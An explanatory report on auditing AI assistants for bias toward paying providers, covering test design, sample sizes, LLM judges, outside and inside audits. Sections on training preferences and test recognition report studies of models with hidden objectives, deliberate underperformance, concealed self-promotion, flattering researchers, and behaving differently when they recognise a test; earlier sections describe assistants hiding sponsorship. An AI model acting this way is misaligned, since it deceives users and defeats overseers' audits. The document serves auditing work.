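A question's wording also affects the answer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that models gave their usual brand 89% of the time when asked to name one, but only 31% when asked to pick. Each comparison must therefore use identical wording, and the test plan should cover several wordings.

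The same work found that models favour their own company's AI assistant but not its other products. To test whether Amazon's assistant favours One Medical, which Amazon owns, a team can give the same cases to other companies' models and compare how often each recommends One Medical. The models will differ in other ways too, but the team can't randomise who owns the clinics.

### A test for each step of the referral

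| What the team tests | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to refer | Whether the company earns a fee on any booking | Extra referrals when self-care or a free service is enough |
| Candidate set | Nothing | Which licensed providers never appear |
| Ranking | The fee, from $0 to $160 | Lift at each fee |
| Presentation | Which provider pays | Warmth, length and omitted drawbacks |
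| Honesty about payment | Whether anyone pays | False denials and false admissions |
| Treatment of rich and poor users | Clues about the user's wealth | Differences in lift |

To test whether fees influence an assistant's decision to refer a user at all, every provider in the test should pay the same fee, so that the fee can influence that decision but not the ranking of providers. Clinicians and lawyers should agree beforehand on the right answer to each case, such as a week of cream for a rash or the legal aid office for a tenant facing eviction. Some cases should require an emergency department, so that an assistant can't pass by never referring anyone.

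Most test cases should be borderline. In the earlier example, a $40 fee lowered the threshold for a referral from 7.5% to 5.5%, so it would not change the referral decision for a user whose chance of benefiting was 1% or 30%. Liu also used packages close to the traveller's decision threshold. Borderline cases make a test more sensitive, but the measured effect will be larger than the average effect in ordinary use.

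The team needs a list of candidates that the company didn't supply, such as a medical board's register. Suppose that 40 licensed dermatologists near the user take her insurance, and 12 of them pay for placement. Over hundreds of conversations, the assistant names ten of the 40, and nine of them pay. A random draw of ten would include nine or more payers less than once in 100,000 draws. Payers may also be more likely to have an online calendar, which could explain some of the difference, so the team should repeat the comparison among dermatologists who have one.

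*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) checked models' recommendations against official registers for the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. It tested one proprietary model with and without web search. Without search, only 10.8% of the doctors the model recommended matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 63.9% with search. The true shares are somewhat higher, because the study counted doctors in the suburbs as unmatched.

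A matching name can also be a coincidence. Every prompt asked for a primary care doctor, so Ibrahim and Zaki checked the specialties of the matched doctors. For an open-weight model without search, 11.4% were in primary care, close to the 13.5% share among clinicians nationally, which suggests that the model had invented names that happened to belong to real doctors. For the proprietary model with search, 97.9% were in primary care.

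A setting unrelated to payment can also change which professionals an assistant recommends. Without search, 18.3% of the financial advisory firms that the proprietary model recommended had a disciplinary disclosure on record, compared with 1.7% with search and 5.1% of all registered firms. A team that compared paid recommendations made without search to unpaid ones made with search would mostly measure the effect of search.

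Varying the fee shows how payment affects the ranking. If lift rises steadily from $20 to $160, the system is probably weighing the fee against match quality. If lift jumps between $0 and $20 and then stays flat, any payment earns roughly the same bonus, as happened with most models in the flight experiments. Capping fees would reduce the bias in the first case but do little in the second.

The simulated user tests the assistant's honesty about payment by asking, "Does anyone pay you if I book with her?" The team should include this question in the unpaid runs as well, because an assistant that always says yes is no more informative than one that always says no. "I don't know" is the right answer if neither the system prompt nor the search results mention payment.

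A test for wealth bias might have the same patient mention being a surgeon in one version and a fast-food worker in another. Her insurance and medical details must stay the same, because changing them could change the best referral.

### How many conversations

A common formula gives the number of conversations needed in each arm, meaning each of the two conditions under comparison:

n per arm ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

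Here p₁ is the rate at which the assistant recommends a provider without the payment, and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

| Rise in the recommendation rate | Conversations per arm, one test | Conversations per arm, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
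| From 30% to 50% | 91 | 172 |
| From 30% to 40% | 353 | 673 |
| From 30% to 35% | 1,372 | 2,614 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition, which is enough to reliably detect a difference between two conditions only if it is about 19 percentage points or more. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials per model, split between wealthier and poorer users, so each comparison had about 50 per group and could reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. Only three of their ten open-weight models showed a statistically significant wealth gap, ranging from 21 to 24 points. But the gap was in the same direction in all ten models, which would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

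A perfect score in 100 trials doesn't rule out bias. An assistant that never recommends the sponsored provider in those trials could still recommend it about 3% of the time, which would mean 30,000 bad referrals in a million.

The last column of the table corrects for running many tests. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on an unbiased assistant, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires a p-value below 0.25% (5% divided by 20) in each test, which nearly doubles the number of conversations needed. Ibrahim and Zaki used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the next smallest with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, so it suits a broad search for problems, though a regulator considering a fine might prefer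 Bonferroni.

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. If a team runs each case ten times and the results within a case have a correlation of 0.3, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many conversations, or about 337 per arm instead of 91. Writing more cases is usually better than repeating the same ones. Repetition can also distort a result. The model without search kept naming the same few large advisory firms, and when Ibrahim and Zaki counted each firm once, the disclosure share fell from 18.3% to 9.0%.

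Detecting a difference in lift between rich and poor users takes about four times as many conversations in total as detecting an overall lift of the same size, so a null result from a small sample is weak evidence that the two groups are treated alike. Communicate reports that the audit of ChatGPT's advertisements found no significant link between race and who saw them, but the researchers cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

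Running the test conversations is affordable. Ibrahim and Zaki paid $163 for 2,010 prompts with web search, or about 8 cents each. At that price, the 2,744 single-turn conversations needed to detect a rise from 30% to 35% would cost about $220. Paying experts to rate the cases would cost far more.

### Scoring the answers

A program can record which provider the assistant recommends by searching the answer for the providers' names. Tone and omissions are harder to score, so a team with thousands of answers will probably use another model to judge them.

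The judge needs precise rules. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) counts an answer as an endorsement if it recommends the product or legal service for the user's need, even with a generic caveat about consulting a licensed professional. To measure omissions, the team can list the drawbacks in each profile, such as a three-week wait, and have the judge mark which ones the answer mentions. If C's wait appears in 80% of the answers when C doesn't pay and in 50% when C does, the payment is causing the assistant to omit it more often.

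Small programming choices can make the scores badly wrong. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight experiments, they limited the judge to 64 tokens, or word fragments. The judge used them all on reasoning before it reached a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of the roughly 65% they expected. In another early version, the judge could read the model's hidden reasoning. It found the words "Sponsoring Partners" there and counted the sponsorship as disclosed, although the user would not have seen those words. The measured rate of hidden sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original.

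Even a judge that works as intended is unreliable in some ways. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A panel of judges helped less than expected because its members tended to make the same mistakes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that simple agreement rates overstated the ability of all 21 judges it tested by 33 to 41 points, compared with a measure that corrects for chance. For example, if 90% of answers are harmless, a judge that calls every answer harmless is right 90% of the time without detecting any harmful ones.

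A team can correct for such errors if people also label a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of biased answers it catches, and its specificity, the share of unbiased answers it clears:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a measured rate of 45% corresponds to a true rate of (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 25%.

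The people must label paid and unpaid answers separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) warns that applying the same correction to everything being compared can even reverse the result. Suppose that 25% of paid answers and 25% of unpaid answers are biased, but the judge's specificity is 70% for paid answers and 90% for unpaid ones. The measured rates of bias are then 45% for paid answers and 30% for unpaid ones. Using the 70% figure to correct both gives rates of 25% and 0%, so the team would report a large effect of payment where none exists.

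### What outsiders can learn

Journalists, academics and competitors can open test accounts, but they can't turn payments on and off. They can use a model's API, the interface through which other software calls it, to put an invented sponsor in their own system prompt, but this tests the model and not the product people use. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most earlier research on chatbots' shopping advice has the same limitation, because it used APIs and questions that the researchers wrote themselves. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that a model's scores on standard tests through an API are not a reliable guide to its scores in a chatbot app. It also cites evidence that the same prompt can produce different answers through an API and in a real user's ChatGPT or Gemini session, because the apps personalise their answers.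 An outside audit should therefore use the app itself. It should also ask each question many times, because repeated requests can produce different names and rankings (*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, 2026).

Testers who can't turn paid placement on and off can get some of the same evidence by comparing recommendations before and after a professional starts or stops paying. Suppose a dermatologist joined a marketplace's paid tier in March, and an assistant recommended her in 12% of test conversations in the two months before and 30% in the two months after, a rise of 18 percentage points. Over the same period, the rate for similar dermatologists who didn't join rose from 14% to 20%, or 6 points. The estimated effect of joining is the difference between the two rises, 12 points.

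This comparison can mislead if a dermatologist joined the paid tier because she had just hired a colleague and had more free appointments, which would make her a better recommendation anyway. The team should check that both groups followed the same trend before March, and that the effect reverses when dermatologists leave the paid tier.

Researchers have used related methods on travel websites. *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, covers more than 18,000 hotels tracked between July 2016 and January 2017. On both booking sites studied, hotels that charged less elsewhere ranked lower in the recommended results, and a larger price gap had a larger effect. The researchers didn't need to see either site's ranking code to find this.

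A marketplace's ratings may themselves be biased. *Does interest alignment between hotels and online travel agencies intensify review manipulations?* (2021) compared a Chinese booking site's partner hotels with similar non-partners, using a travel search engine as a benchmark. The partners had abnormally high ratings on the booking site. A team that measures match quality by a marketplace's own star ratings could therefore miss the bias it is testing for.

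Providers can run experiments that outsiders can't, because they decide whether to pay for placement. For example, if 40 Zocdoc practices agreed to pause their spending in randomly chosen weeks, researchers could check whether the practices' doctors disappeared from Gemini's answers as well as from Zocdoc's marketplace. The practices would lose some new patients in those weeks, so the researchers might have to compensate them.

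Outsiders can test whether payment influences an assistant's recommendations by comparing the professionals it recommends with those who pay for placement. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, made a similar comparison between the mutual funds that financial publications recommended and the companies that had advertised there. After controlling for the funds' characteristics and past mentions, they found that three personal finance publications tended to recommend their past advertisers' funds, while two national newspapers did not. If the pattern had arisen only because good funds advertise more, it should have appeared in the newspapers too.

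The available figures don't yet show whether chatbots favour advertisers in their answers. Search Engine Land inferred from Deda's data that buying an advertisement doesn't make a brand much more likely to appear in ChatGPT's answers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* adds that Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser in 11.53% of its advertisement placements, about three times ChatGPT's rate. This difference doesn't prove that Google favours advertisers, because about one in seven ChatGPT advertisements had nothing to do with the question, and there is no reason to cite an irrelevant company in an answer.

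The launch of advertisements in a new country allows a better test for bias. OpenAI (2026) announced that its advertising pilot would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and repeated that ChatGPT's answers would remain independent. A team can check whether advertisers' brands become more common in the answers by asking the same questions before and after such a launch, and also in a country without advertisements.

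### What insiders can inspect

| Access | What the team can do | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts in the app | Measure real answers and follow providers who start or stop paying | Why a provider appears |
| The model's API | Randomise payments in an invented product | The real system prompt, ranking code and marketplace |
| Contracts, prompts, code and logs | Randomise payments in a copy of the real product | A preference acquired in training |
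| Model weights and training data | Compare versions and examine what training rewarded | A preference that appears only in rare situations |

An auditor inside the company should begin with the contracts, which show who pays, how much and for what. They also show payments that don't appear in the software under an obvious name, such as a yearly bonus for exceeding a set number of bookings. The history of the system prompt shows when someone added or removed a sentence about partners.

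The auditor can test the ranking directly by rerunning 10,000 past searches from the logs with every fee set to zero and counting how often the top provider changes. If it changes in 300 of them, fees decided 3% of the top recommendations. The company must first remove names and other personal details from the logs, because the searches describe users' medical and legal problems.

Rerunning the logs would miss dermatologist A if the marketplace never listed her, so an insider still needs the comparison with the licence register. An insider should also look for indirect effects of fees. For example, a ranking formula may leave out the fee but give extra weight to "partner quality", a score that only paying practices receive.

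### Preferences from training

If training has made the model favour bookings or a particular provider, changing the fee in a test may have no effect, because the preference no longer depends on the fee. A developer that kept an earlier version of the model can run the same cases through both versions. Otherwise, the auditor has to search for a preference without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. In another exercise that year, Taylor and colleagues found that auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't identify those that deliberately underperformed.

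*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 56 models and an AI investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion, and most had learned not to admit it when asked. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many fragments of text for the tested model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed what the tested model had learned in training. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

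Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompt-based methods. One tool that pushed the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then confessed to faults they didn't have. A model's confession to taking commissions therefore shouldn't count as proof on its own.

The results are more encouraging for referrals than the averages suggest. The investigator reliably identified self-promotion through conversation alone, because it showed in ordinary answers. An auditor of referrals also starts with a specific suspicion, which the investigator did not have. But behaviours that depended on the situation could be much harder to find. Without special tools, the investigator rarely noticed that one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An assistant that favoured one clinic chain only when a patient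 had generous insurance could go unnoticed in the same way.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally represent test prompts differently from real ones. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

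A model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned one unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misbehaviour more likely in some cases.

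None of this work tested whether models hide commercial bias, and a model may not treat following a partner instruction as wrong. But a tidy list of three dermatologists with ratings to two decimal places looks like a test. To make cases more realistic, a team can base them on real conversations, with the users' consent, and include spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. It can also ask the model after each conversation whether the conversation was a test, then check whether the lift is smaller in the ones the model labels as tests.

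A company can run a stronger test on its own assistant by randomising a small part of live traffic. It could set all fees to zero for a random one in a hundred searches and compare the recommendations with those other users receive. The users in the test would be ordinary users, so neither the model nor the ranking code could distinguish them from the rest. The test would not harm them, because it would only remove the influence of fees from their referrals.

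### Who should run and publish the audit

The company can test every change before release, which no outsider can do. But it loses money if a test finds profitable bias, so its own results shouldn't be the only evidence. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest much like that of an assistant paid by dermatologists, since it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. A regulator or an independent body could choose the auditor instead, and the company could pay a fixed fee whatever the result. Academics and consumer groups should continue to test the public app, partly to check that it behaves like the version the auditor saw.

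The auditor should commit to its plan before it starts. Ibrahim and Zaki froze their prompts and recorded a digital fingerprint of them before sending any, so they couldn't quietly drop questions that gave awkward answers. The published report should cover every test, even those that found nothing, and include the prompts, answers, scoring code and dates. The code matters because a written description of the method wouldn't have revealed Maier and colleagues' early errors. The company may ask the auditor to withhold patients' details and security weaknesses, but it shouldn't be able to veto a finding. The auditor should also keep some test cases secret so that the company can't train its model on them.

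Liu proposes that an audit should end with a sentence that a company can quote in a compliance report. For the invented results above, it might read: "In March 2027, a dermatologist who started paying received 25 more recommendations per 100 conversations, at an average cost to the user of $11." The date belongs in the sentence because the result applies only to the model, prompt, ranking code and fees tested. A company that changes any of them should repeat the test before quoting the result again.
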